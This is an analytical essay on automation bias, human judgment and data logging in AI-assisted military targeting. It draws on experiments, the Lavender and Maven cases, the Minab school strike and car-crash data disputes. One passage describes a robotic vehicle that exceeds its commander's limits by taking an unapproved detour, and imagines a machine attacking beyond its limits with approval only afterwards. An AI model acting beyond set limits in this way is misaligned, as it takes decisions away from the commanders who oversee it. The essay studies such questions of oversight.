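Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, showed people eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each. A symbol on each marked the people there as enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. Participants could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a simulated missile.

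When the robot disagreed, 135 students changed their answers 58% of the time, and 423 American adults online did so 67% of the time. In these cases, the students' accuracy fell from 72% to 54%, and the online group's fell from 65% to 41%, which is worse than chance.

The participants had some reason to follow the robot's advice. They didn't know the advice was random, and nobody told them whether their earlier answers had been right. Those who changed their answers had rated their confidence at only about 50 out of 100, and the online group thought the robot was better at the task than they were. Taking advice from a better source makes sense when one is almost guessing. Their mistake was to assume the robot was a better source, without any evidence and after it had told them it could be wrong.

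These people paid attention, gave their own answer and then reconsidered it. A log of this would look like careful review, but the advice made their decisions much worse. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task does not resemble real military targeting and wasn't especially stressful, and they recommend testing people with relevant expertise.

Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023 preprint, article published in 2024) used a much larger sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from an aircraft's shape whether it was friendly or hostile. They then got advice, randomly right or wrong, from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst.

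Participants changed their answers after 23% of the recommendations. Since the advice should have contradicted them about half the time, they changed their answers in at most 46% of disagreements, less often than in Holbrook's experiments. With AI advice, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people who knew least about AI, peaked at 25% for those who knew a little more, and fell to 16% for those who knew most. These estimates measure how much people relied on the advice, but they don't show how often it misled them because they include switches to correct answers.

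### Studies with military participants

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the aircraft experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the easier rounds, and the civilians did so in 9.0%.

These percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. A separate analysis covered only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as skill at the task. It estimated the chance of following that advice at about 8% for the cadets and 18% for the civilians. Sensibly, the cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answers if the researchers described the source of the advice as well tested.

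The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, but this seems to be an overestimate. The paper describes a test limited to advice that contradicted the participant, but the analysis counts 516 rounds, which is close to the total number of easier rounds with any AI advice. The 236 cadets did five easier rounds each, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, which gives about 520. So the 45% probably includes many rounds in which the AI confirmed an answer that was already right and the cadet sensibly kept it.

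A larger experiment provides stronger evidence against the idea that people trust AI blindly. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real AI targeting system, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Yahli Shereshevsky, who ran the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, summarizes it in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve strikes based on information from human intelligence officers than on information from the AI, especially if many civilians were at risk. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

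This is important evidence against the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a machine recommends. But people can be warier of a machine than of a colleague without properly checking either one's recommendations. More detailed information removed the difference between the two groups. That is good if it helped people recognize sound recommendations, but worrying if it only made all recommendations more persuasive. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite research suggesting that poor explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

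*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes another study, in which people decided whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with or without AI labels on the objects in view. In fairly simple scenes, where people trusted their own eyes, the labels had no significant effect.

These results can be reconciled by looking at what participants could check. Holbrook's participants had to rely on a shaky memory, so they had little basis for questioning the robot's advice, while the cadets and the people in the Australian study could check the picture for themselves. Automation bias is therefore likely to be worst when the operator can't independently confirm what the machine reports, which may be common when a system combines intelligence from many sources.

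Logs would not be much easier to interpret if automation bias were rare. Officers who distrust AI advice in general may reject a sound recommendation with as little thought as others give to approving a bad one, so even a refusal doesn't prove that an officer used judgment. The aircraft experiments also tested only whether people accept wrong advice, not whether they fail to act when a machine gives no warning. Operators who supervise with a veto are especially at risk of that second mistake.

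Most of these experiments also do not test teams. The Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know* describes research on flight crews who received wrong automated cues. They followed the cues more often than crews with a paper checklist, and talked less to each other before deciding. If the same is true of weapon crews, a recording of their conversation might show over-reliance that individual gaze logs would not. But an experienced crew may also be quiet because everyone knows what to do.

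### Is attention at least necessary?

An armed force could accept all this and still defend attention logs. Gaze data is better evidence that an operator skipped a panel than that they reviewed it. If judgment requires attention, a log could therefore be better evidence that an operator didn't exercise judgment than that they did.

The argument works well in simple cases. Suppose an operator receives a new recommendation, has no other information about the target, and approves the recommendation without looking at the screen. That operator can't have formed a reasoned view of whether the attack should go ahead. An inquiry could conclude this without knowing what the operator was thinking, and the conclusion would be hard to dispute if the tracker was working.

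An operator has to pay attention at some point before making a decision, but that may happen before the period a log covers. Suppose an officer spends two hours on Monday studying a compound, and decides that an attack would be justified if a certain truck arrives and the courtyard is empty. On Tuesday the truck arrives, and the officer glances at the courtyard and approves the attack within three seconds. Someone who read only Tuesday's log could conclude that the officer hardly thought about the decision, although most of the thinking took place on Monday. The glance still matters, because Monday's work could not establish whether anyone was in the courtyard on Tuesday.

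The important judgment may also belong to someone else. Captain Rogers relied on reports from the crew, and the ground commander in Uruzgan relied on what others said about the video, so a record of where either man was looking would have been of little use. JUSTICE, a journal of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, describes Israeli procedures that divide target approval into steps, including checks that the target is military and measures to limit harm to civilians. Under such a system, an officer at the last step might reasonably rely on a colleague's check instead of repeating it.

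Sometimes a general rule matters more than an operator's judgment of each case. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin think the use of Lavender, an Israeli system that helps to identify suspected combatants in Gaza, reflected the levels of confidence that commanders were willing to accept. They think early reports suggesting that operators had only seconds to consider each strike were probably incorrect. If they are right, the choice of a confidence level may have affected more lives than any operator's review, and it would be recorded in an order or a setting. They also warn that senior officers are at fault if they write standing procedures that require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants.

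A force still can't answer every bad log by saying that the thinking happened elsewhere, because each person in a chain can assume that someone else has done the thinking, as Carlson did when he kept his assessment to himself. An inquiry should be able to ask who considered the decisive fact, when, and whether their conclusion reached the person who authorized the attack. In Uruzgan, it fairly clearly did not. The drone crew had seen or heard reasons to doubt that the convoy was hostile, but the ground commander approved the strike without a fair account of them.

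## What a target decision requires and who makes it

A driver supervising a car has to spot hazards and avoid them, and after a crash people rarely disagree about what the driver should have done. An attack is harder to judge because its purpose is to cause harm. Whether it was lawful depends on what the target was, what military advantage the attackers expected, how much harm to civilians they expected, and what they did to reduce it. Records of where an operator looked and what their hands did provide little evidence about any of this. In a planned strike, other people have usually made most of these judgments before the operator sees the target.

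### Why the outcome is weak evidence

According to *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026), military robots differ from civilian ones in three ways. People use them to do harm, an enemy is trying to defeat them, and armed forces want to make decisions faster than that enemy. The enemy matters most for an operator's log because soldiers may hide a missile launcher under a market awning or set up a decoy in a field, whereas nobody disguises a stopped truck to fool drivers. An operator can study a good decoy for ten minutes and still be wrong through no fault of their own.

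Investigators can't work backward from the result of an attack as confidently as NHTSA did with the Autopilot crashes. When a car on a clear road hits a stopped truck, the crash itself is good evidence that something went wrong. But a lawful attack may kill civilians, and a crew that fires at a house without checking who is inside has broken the law even if the house turns out to be full of enemy soldiers. Investigators therefore need to know what the attackers knew and considered beforehand.

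### The legal tests for an attack

The law of war sets three main tests for a target decision. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, spells them out. The United States never ratified the treaty, but it accepts versions of all three tests.

Distinction means attackers may aim only at fighters, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and objects that give the enemy a military advantage. A school is normally a civilian object, but it can lose its protection if soldiers use it as a base.

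Proportionality concerns civilians whom attackers don't aim at but expect to harm. Attackers must not go ahead if that harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage they expect. The rule doesn't set a ratio of harm to advantage. One civilian death might be excessive if the target is an empty supply truck, but not if the target is a launcher about to fire on a city. People who agree on all the facts can still disagree about cases between these two.

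Attackers must take steps, called precautions, to spare civilians. They must do what is feasible to verify the target, and choose weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm. They must also call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive.

Courts judge a commander on the information reasonably available at the time. The Israeli military (IDF) told the Guardian that, under the proportionality rule, commanders assess a strike on "all the information available to them before the strike", not on its results in hindsight. This standard protects a commander who plans carefully but kills a family that moved in an hour earlier, and gives much less protection to one who never checked who was there. In *Galić*, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable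 use of the available information, would have expected.

An attack record therefore has to preserve the information the decision-maker had in front of them, including that day's version of the target file. It should also help an investigator find out what else the decision-maker could have checked. Steering torque and gaze data do neither. An eye tracker might show that a commander looked at an estimate of civilian deaths for ten seconds, but not whether the estimate was based on the previous night's drone video or a five-year-old census.

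Even recording the estimate may not be enough. Suppose an analyst expects one civilian death. That could mean a caretaker who never leaves the building, or it could be the average of an 80% chance that the building is empty and a 20% chance that a family of five is inside. A commander might sensibly wait an hour in the second case but would gain nothing by waiting in the first. If the record contains only the estimate of one death, nobody can tell which situation the commander thought they were in.

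The legal scholar Lena Trabucco, writing for the Modern War Institute, suggests that an operator may respond differently to a 95% probability that the target is an enemy than to a 5% probability that it is not. The record should show which wording the operator read.

### A planned strike, step by step

Missy Cummings, the engineering professor who called torque a poor measure of attention, used to fly fighters for the US Navy. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she explains that forces typically plan attacks on fixed targets days or weeks ahead. A team picks the target, and a senior official approves it in consultation with lawyers. The pilot then confirms the weapon's release under set rules.

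The table follows an invented strike on a warehouse that may contain rockets. Armed forces divide the work differently, and one person may do several of these jobs.

| Person | What they decide | What trace they leave |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analyst | Whether the warehouse holds rockets | Reports and images, with their dates; perhaps a note of any doubts |
| Civilian-harm analyst | How many civilians an attack would probably hurt, for each weapon and time of day | The estimate and the data behind it |
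| Legal adviser | Whether to advise that the plan is lawful | A written opinion, or only a remark in a meeting |
| Commander | Whether the advantage justifies the expected harm, and under what conditions to attack | A signed order, often without reasons |
| Pilot or console operator | Whether the conditions still hold at the moment of release | Button presses, video, radio traffic and possibly gaze data |

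The operator has the least discretion in a target decision but may leave the most data. At the rate of Ford's camera, 90 seconds at a console would produce 450 gaze readings, while the commander's hour of deliberation might produce one signature. An inquiry that began with the most detailed record would therefore begin with the operator.

The weapon operator still has some judgment to exercise. As Cummings notes, a pilot can call off the mission if civilians are in the area, though a pilot who is also flying the aircraft and watching for enemy fire is likely to miss things. Some weapons carry a camera that sends pictures until impact, so the operator has a short time to steer the weapon away. The operator is often the only person who can check facts that change by the minute, such as whether a bus has stopped outside a targeted warehouse. Analysts are responsible for determining whether the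 building is a warehouse.

In May 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists and injuring more than 20 people. The intended target was a Yugoslav supply warehouse about 500 yards away. The CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and the review process failed to catch the mistake. A cockpit log could have recorded an alert crew hitting the point it was ordered to hit.

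An operator's own record matters more when the target appears suddenly. In April 1994, American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawks for Iraqi helicopters and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. The pilots made the identification themselves, so a record of what they saw would be central to any inquiry. But someone on the radar plane supporting them had cleared the Black Hawks to enter the area, and the controller talking to the pilots didn't know that. According to Cummings, one government investigation counted 130 human errors that contributed to the accident.

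Software can also start such a decision. *Maven's dawn*, an investigation by Shabibi (2026) for the monitoring group Airwars, describes how this happened during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. An American program called Project Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died, and a survivor said they were farm workers giving him a lift home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

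If the survivor was right, Maven's detection was still accurate, because there was a vehicle. The test of distinction depended on who was inside, and a log of the detection and the order to attack would not show what the commander knew about the occupants.

### Lavender and the 20-second approval

Many accounts of fast approvals go back to an April 2024 investigation by the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call into Lavender, which they described as an AI system for marking suspected militants in Gaza. According to Fortune (2024), their unnamed sources said that Lavender had listed as many as 37,000 people, with an accuracy of about 90%.

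Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) reproduces a passage on review times that relies on one source, who said officers often acted as a "rubber stamp". The source added that they personally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorizing a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. The army did not require officers to check thoroughly why the machine had chosen someone.

Other testimony in the Guardian supports parts of this. According to Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*, one officer claimed to have had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Sources also said that several people used to discuss each target and a legal adviser signed off on it, but that superiors pressed for more targets after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023.

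If the account is accurate, the check was poor however long it took. Confirming that the target is a man catches a mistake only if the system has marked a woman. At 90% accuracy, a list of 37,000 would include about 3,700 people who didn't belong on it, and every man among them would pass the check.

The IDF denies using AI to identify terrorists. It describes the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and its procedures call for a separate assessment of military advantage and civilian harm for every strike.

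Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds these accounts partly compatible and asks what checking took place after the machine's initial analysis. The IDF described what its rules required, while the officers described what they did, and soldiers can break rules or learn to satisfy them quickly. But one person's estimate of their own habits isn't an army-wide average, and Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin doubt that reviews were so short. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders can't fully verify the claims without access to the systems.

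A log of approval times alone wouldn't settle the dispute, because the officer may have been relying on a colleague's check. A record of that check, showing who examined the person, which intelligence they opened and when, would be more useful. If the IDF has such a record for most of the targets it struck, its account becomes much more believable, but the officers' account does if the IDF recorded only the final approvals.

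Reviewing 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and more than 12,000 hours at 20 minutes each, which creates an incentive to hurry. But an analyst who spends 20 minutes on a name could still approve the wrong person if the data is faulty. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

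### Thousands of strikes on Iran

By 2026 the United States was using similar tools on a larger scale. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, they struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). They used the Maven Smart System, targeting software made by Palantir that grew out of Project Maven.

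Nobody seems to have published how long people took to approve these targets or how many they rejected, and we can't work out either from the totals. A thousand strikes in a day is an average of one every 86 seconds, but if 20 officials had shared the approvals that day, each could have spent 29 minutes on a target. Planners also probably approved many of the targets well before the war began.

Larger figures need similar care. Hvylya's *From 100 to 5,000 Targets a Day* relays an extract from journalist Katrina Manson's book on Maven. According to the extract, computer vision took American forces from under 100 targets a day to 1,000, and adding language models raised the number to 5,000. The Iran campaign averaged about 430 a day in its first month, so 5,000 looks more like a capacity than a count of strikes. In Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson cautions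 that the pace in Iran may not be due to AI.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said that people would always make the final decisions, while AI could turn work that once took hours or days into seconds (RTÉ). If people still make the final decision but the machine's part shrinks from a day to a few seconds, human review becomes the slowest step, and commanders will feel pressure to shorten it. At a hearing in Washington in September, critics warned that AI targeting may outpace human checks (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

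Maven could produce a detailed log of a strike decision that leaves out the legal questions. In public demonstrations described in CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a user selects a target that the AI has detected, compares the available aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the strike and watches the result. A record of these steps would show why the user chose one aircraft over another, but not why anyone thought the target was military.

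### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Michigan Public, 2026) reports that it killed at least 165 civilians, and *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that it killed more than 170 people.

The school building had once been part of a neighboring military base. Satellite images suggest that a fence had separated the two since sometime between 2013 and 2016. American investigators found in a preliminary assessment that the United States was responsible, and that old data from the Defense Intelligence Agency had led to the school's selection as a target. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) takes these details from the New York Times.

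Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that people familiar with the case blamed human error, not AI. An internet search might have prevented the attack, because the school appeared in Iranian business listings. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military also missed a note identifying the building as a school. American doctrine includes an optional process, target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for vetting.

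Under the legal standard, a commander can't justify a strike just by showing that the file listed the target as a military base. An investigator would ask whether checking the file was feasible. If looking at a recent satellite image and searching the internet took half an hour per target, checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or one working week for 13 analysts. Real vetting may take much longer, but lack of time is a weaker excuse for people planning the first day of a campaign than for a crew with a missile heading toward it.

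The person who released the missile was probably in the worst position to discover any of this. A perfect log of that person's attention would be nearly irrelevant, but the date on the intelligence file would be among the most important facts in the case. The public has seen little of this evidence. In early July, more than 120 days after the strike, the administration had not directly accepted blame or formally released the Pentagon's findings, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). On July 13, lawmakers were demanding the findings, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026).

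### Where human control belongs

Hepworth and colleagues note that UN experts have moved from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The new phrase still doesn't specify whose judgment counts or when, and there are at least four views on this.

Article 36, the organization that introduced the older phrase, wanted human control over each attack. Its 2013 report required that operators and planners have enough information about the target, the surroundings and the weapon's effects, that a person start the attack with a positive act, and that the people responsible answer for the outcome. The best argument for this view is that an attack's lawfulness depends on facts about a particular place and time, such as who is in a courtyard, and a commander can't know these months in advance.

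Trabucco objects to each requirement in the Modern War Institute article, arguing that the law already requires adequate information, that a compulsory human act gives up the speed that makes autonomy useful, and that accountability after the event doesn't change how the machine behaves. The second objection is the most serious, at least for missile defense. The first is less damaging because armed forces can fail to do what the law requires, as Minab suggests, and a record for each attack would help expose such failures. On the third, accountability can make people more careful about when they use the machine, even if it doesn't change the machine's behavior.

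Others want to spread control across a weapon's whole life cycle. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* describes a chain of judgments by developers, commanders and operators, and argues that operators in some ways have the least control. Developers who train a system on unrepresentative data may cause it to misidentify targets repeatedly, and an operator with only a few seconds to decide may never notice. Commanders can restrict where, when and against what the weapon operates. On this view, a force would need to keep training data, test results and orders as carefully as console logs.

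The article also says states must specify who exercises judgment, when and where. A force that did so in advance would find it harder to claim after a bad strike that the judgment was made elsewhere.

Hepworth and colleagues propose "meaningful human command" instead of control. A commander would tell the machine what to achieve and within what limits, as they would tell a trusted subordinate, and the machine would decide how. They argue that constant human control gives up the advantage of speed and fails when an enemy jams the radio link.

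In their example, a robotic vehicle is carrying a wounded soldier to surgery, with orders to consult the commander about any detour that adds more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree forces a 7% detour. The vehicle's message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves it only once it is under way. This seems sensible when the aim is to save a life and the vehicle could still turn back. If the machine had exceeded its limits by attacking a building, the log might contain the same late approval, but it would have been too late for the commander to prevent the attack. A record of command would therefore have to distinguish permission given in advance from acceptance afterwards.

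Cummings goes furthest in moving the burden away from the operator, arguing that people under time pressure make so many mistakes that giving them the final decision is often not meaningful control. Cummings argues that a senior person should certify that the target is legitimate, and that the weapon should have to pass strict tests showing that it identifies targets better than people do. If a weapon ever passed, Cummings believes armed forces would have a duty to use it. Cummings would also end American weapon makers' legal protection from liability for battlefield accidents.

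In 2019, Cummings thought computer vision was far too unreliable to meet the standard for moving targets, and that engineers didn't know how to test for all the ways it could fail. Image recognition has improved a great deal since then, but the testing problem is harder to solve because an enemy will look for situations that the tests left out. Test results also describe average performance, so they can't establish that a particular attack was lawful. Even perfect certification wouldn't have stopped the missile from hitting the embassy in Belgrade, because people gave it the wrong coordinates. Cummings accepts that such mistakes happen but considers the line of accountability "quite clear", which seems optimistic given the months of official silence after Minab.

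Much of the disagreement is about whether the last person in the chain prevents more bad attacks than they cause. The helicopter crews in Uruzgan stopped firing when they saw bright clothing, while the F-15 pilots over Iraq shot down aircraft from their own side. A few cases like these can't show which is more common. Armed forces could compare the attacks that operators rightly called off with the ones they got wrong, but they would have to keep records of the called-off attacks.

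## Storing and controlling the data in cars and in combat

Investigators of the two Ford crashes could read the gaze data only because Ford agreed to help, and some of the data they wanted had never been saved. The same problems would arise with a weapon's record, along with jamming, gunfire and an owner that may be under investigation.

### From trigger to interpretation

A car doesn't keep most of what its sensors measure. It holds the last few seconds of data in a temporary memory, called a buffer, and keeps overwriting it until something triggers a permanent copy. In the Fords, the main trigger was the airbag control module, which starts recording when the car's acceleration changes sharply enough. The driver monitoring module saved data only if BlueCruise was on and at least one of these things happened: the airbag module activated, the driver braked suddenly, or the car began emergency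 braking.

A failed attack doesn't jolt a weapon console the way a crash jolts a car. A mistaken approval produces the same signals as a sound one, and people may not learn of the mistake for weeks. The console would therefore have to save data from around the time of every recommendation, including those the operator refused.

The table shows what data each source kept from the two crashes, according to the NTSB. Telematics are data that a car sends wirelessly to its maker.

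| Source | San Antonio | Philadelphia | Who retrieved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbag module | Last 5 seconds | Last 5 seconds | Police |
| Driver monitoring module | Last 5 seconds | Last 5 seconds | Ford, with its supplier's help |
| BlueCruise module | Nothing | Last 2 seconds | Ford |
| Continuous telematics | About 10 minutes, ending 5 minutes 30 seconds before impact | Nothing from the trip | Ford |
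| Driver monitoring telematics | Changes and alerts, up to 6 seconds before impact | Changes and alerts, up to 23 seconds before impact | Ford |

The BlueCruise module in the San Antonio crash should have shown whether the car's sensors had detected the stopped Honda, but it was empty. Ford suggested that the car had lost power before it could save the data. But police video showed the hazard lights flashing after the crash, so the car still had some power. The NTSB never found out why the module failed.

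In Philadelphia, the module worked as Ford had designed it, but two seconds of data weren't enough to show how the car ahead had moved before it swerved away. The forward camera's pictures were only 120 by 160 pixels. In one of them, investigators couldn't tell whether the stopped car's side lights were on or just reflecting the Ford's headlights.

Investigators were lucky to have the telematics that recorded the alerts before both crashes, because the program that collected them covered a limited number of randomly selected cars. The continuous program also covered both cars, but Ford had built it to evaluate BlueCruise, not to capture crashes.

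Police could read the airbag modules themselves. For the driver monitoring data, Ford needed a tool that isn't sold commercially and help from the system's supplier. Without Ford, neither the NTSB nor the police could have established that BlueCruise was on.

A decrypted log can still be easy to misread. The Philadelphia module listed the vehicle ahead as "Moving" for about a second while the Ford approached a stopped car. The sensors had detected no vehicle at that point, and "Moving" was the default value. The module also recorded a driver override, but 0.2 seconds after impact, so the override can't have been an attempt to avoid the crash. A collision warning appears in the log just before impact, but this shows only that the software requested one, not that the driver saw or heard it.

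A weapon log could mislead readers in the same ways. "Civilians: 0" might mean that someone searched the area and found no civilians, or that nobody searched. The console should store "not checked" as a separate value, and record both when the software requested a warning and when the warning appeared on the screen.

### Recorder rules in the United States and Europe

American law doesn't require cars to have an event data recorder, but NHTSA estimates that 99.5% of 2021 models could record crash data. A federal rule, Part 563, specifies what a recorder must store if a car has one. In 2024 NHTSA extended the required recording period from five seconds to 20, and raised the rate from two readings a second to ten. The rule doesn't cover partial automation or automatic emergency braking, so a recorder can comply without showing whether a person or a computer was steering.

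The NTSB has asked for this to change since 2017, after it investigated a fatal crash in Williston, Florida. In 2024 regulators planned a first step toward such a rule, but they dropped the plan in 2025. The NTSB asked again in April 2026. It wants new cars with partial automation to record when the system was available, when it was on or would not switch on, what alerts it gave and what faults it had.

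The European Union has required recorders in new car models since July 2022 and in all new cars since July 2024. The recorders must store the state of the car's safety and accident-avoidance systems. The rules don't name partial automation, but the NTSB thinks they effectively cover it because they include adaptive cruise control and automatic steering.

European law also requires the recorder's data to be anonymous and lets the authorities use it only for accident research and analysis. The data is meant mainly for learning why cars crash, and less for deciding who should pay or go to prison.

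Armed forces would have to make a similar choice. Operators may be more open about their mistakes if nobody can use a record to punish them, but the families of people killed in a wrongful attack will want someone held responsible. After serious aircraft accidents, the US Air Force can run two investigations. A safety board can promise witnesses confidentiality, and a separate accident board produces a report for the public. A force could handle attack records the same way, provided it didn't use the confidential inquiry as a reason to withhold the underlying data from the public one.

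### The maker as custodian

In 2018, Tesla stored crash data in a format that only the company could read (Fortune, 2018). Investigators also needed Tesla's cooperation to get the data its cars had transmitted. A company in that position can choose which facts become public first.

In March 2018 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, killing the driver, who had been playing a game on his phone. A week later, Tesla wrote on its blog that he had received several visual warnings and one audible one earlier in the drive. The NTSB objected to Tesla releasing this information during its investigation, according to Fortune (2018). The NTSB later wrote in its preliminary report that the warnings had come more than 15 minutes before the crash. Tesla's statement was accurate, but a reader could easily have concluded that the driver had ignored warnings moments before the crash.

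Elon Musk defended the release by writing that Tesla publishes critical crash data "immediately & always will". A crash in Florida the next year led to a long fight over data that Tesla said it didn't have.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

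The car automatically sent Tesla a "collision snapshot", data that included what its cameras had detected. After Tesla's servers confirmed receipt, the car marked its own copy for deletion, which is standard for Teslas. About two months later, a Florida Highway Patrol investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service center. A technician there copied some data for him but told him it was corrupted. Thadani and Siddiqui reconstruct these events from court records and testimony in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*.

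Benavides Leon's family and Angulo sued Tesla, and in May 2023 they began asking for the crash data. Tesla searched its index, didn't find the snapshot and concluded that the car had never sent it. In 2024 the plaintiffs got the computers back from the Highway Patrol. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot computer, but the plaintiffs' consultant, a hacker known as greentheonly, objected because starting it could set off software updates and destroy the evidence. He worked from a copy instead, and within minutes he found the data and proof that Tesla had received it. Tesla then acknowledged that it had the snapshot all along.

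In the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), Judge Beth Bloom was not persuaded that Tesla had deliberately withheld or tried to destroy evidence. She found a "negligent failure" to locate and produce it, and made Tesla pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering and testing it. The plaintiffs' lawyers still believe that Tesla acted on purpose. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, an Autopilot engineer testified that someone at the company had probably acted to delete the copy of the data on its central database. Tesla's lawyer called the company's handling of the data "clumsy" but denied any impropriety.

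At the trial, both sides relied on the recovered data. A video made from it shows the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. Tesla argued that McGee would have had plenty of time to react if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs argued that the car had failed to warn him that the road was ending.

At 62 mph, a car covers 170 feet in about 1.9 seconds, too little time for most drivers to respond and stop. The car's detections therefore don't establish that McGee had enough time, so Tesla's argument depends on how early he could have seen the signs and reflectors at the end of the road. The plaintiffs also said other logs showed that the car's radar detected the SUV from more than 350 feet away, about 3.8 seconds before impact. If so, an earlier warning might have helped.

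In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and awarded about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages against it. Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages, as Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reported. A business coalition filed a brief supporting Tesla. The court doesn't seem to have ruled yet, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending.

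The plaintiffs recovered the data because the police had kept the computers for five years and a judge could order Tesla to cooperate. Those conditions may not be enough next time. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access and that he couldn't extract the data from a similar crash today. If a weapon's maker or operator holds the only readable copy of a record, an inquiry will depend on that organization's honesty and on how well it keeps its files.

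### The Tempe crash and the nearest human

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and Uber employed Rafaela Vasquez to sit behind the wheel and step in if it made a mistake. Video from a cabin camera showed Vasquez looking down repeatedly, including for several seconds shortly before the impact. Records from a streaming service showed that a television program was playing on her phone.

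Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for charging Uber with a crime. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the next year, and the cabin video was central to the case against her. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser charge, and received three years of supervised probation.

The NTSB's 2019 report also named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the immediate cause, but found much more to criticize at Uber. The car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one, and had no adequate way to keep operators from becoming complacent. Its managers could have reviewed the cabin video to see whether operators were watching the road, but they rarely did. Those reviews could have exposed the problem in time to fix it, but the video was mostly used as evidence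 for a prosecution.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes this pattern by comparing operators to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. When an automated system fails, the nearest human may take the blame, even if they had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and the organization behind it. Elish's examples include the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

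Vasquez is a difficult case for this argument because her job was to watch the road and she evidently wasn't doing it. Elish's account fits better when an operator had almost no time or was relying on false information. The operator also doesn't inevitably get all the blame. The Benavides jury put most of the responsibility on McGee, but it had evidence about Autopilot's design and marketing as well as about him, and it held Tesla partly responsible.

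A weapon operator may leave more data than anyone else, so a force would also have to keep records of the software's errors, the quota and the commander's instructions. Otherwise its investigators are likely to look no further than the most junior person involved.

### What combat does to a record

A crashed car usually stays where the police can find it, but in combat the enemy may try to cut the link that carries the data or destroy the equipment that stores it.

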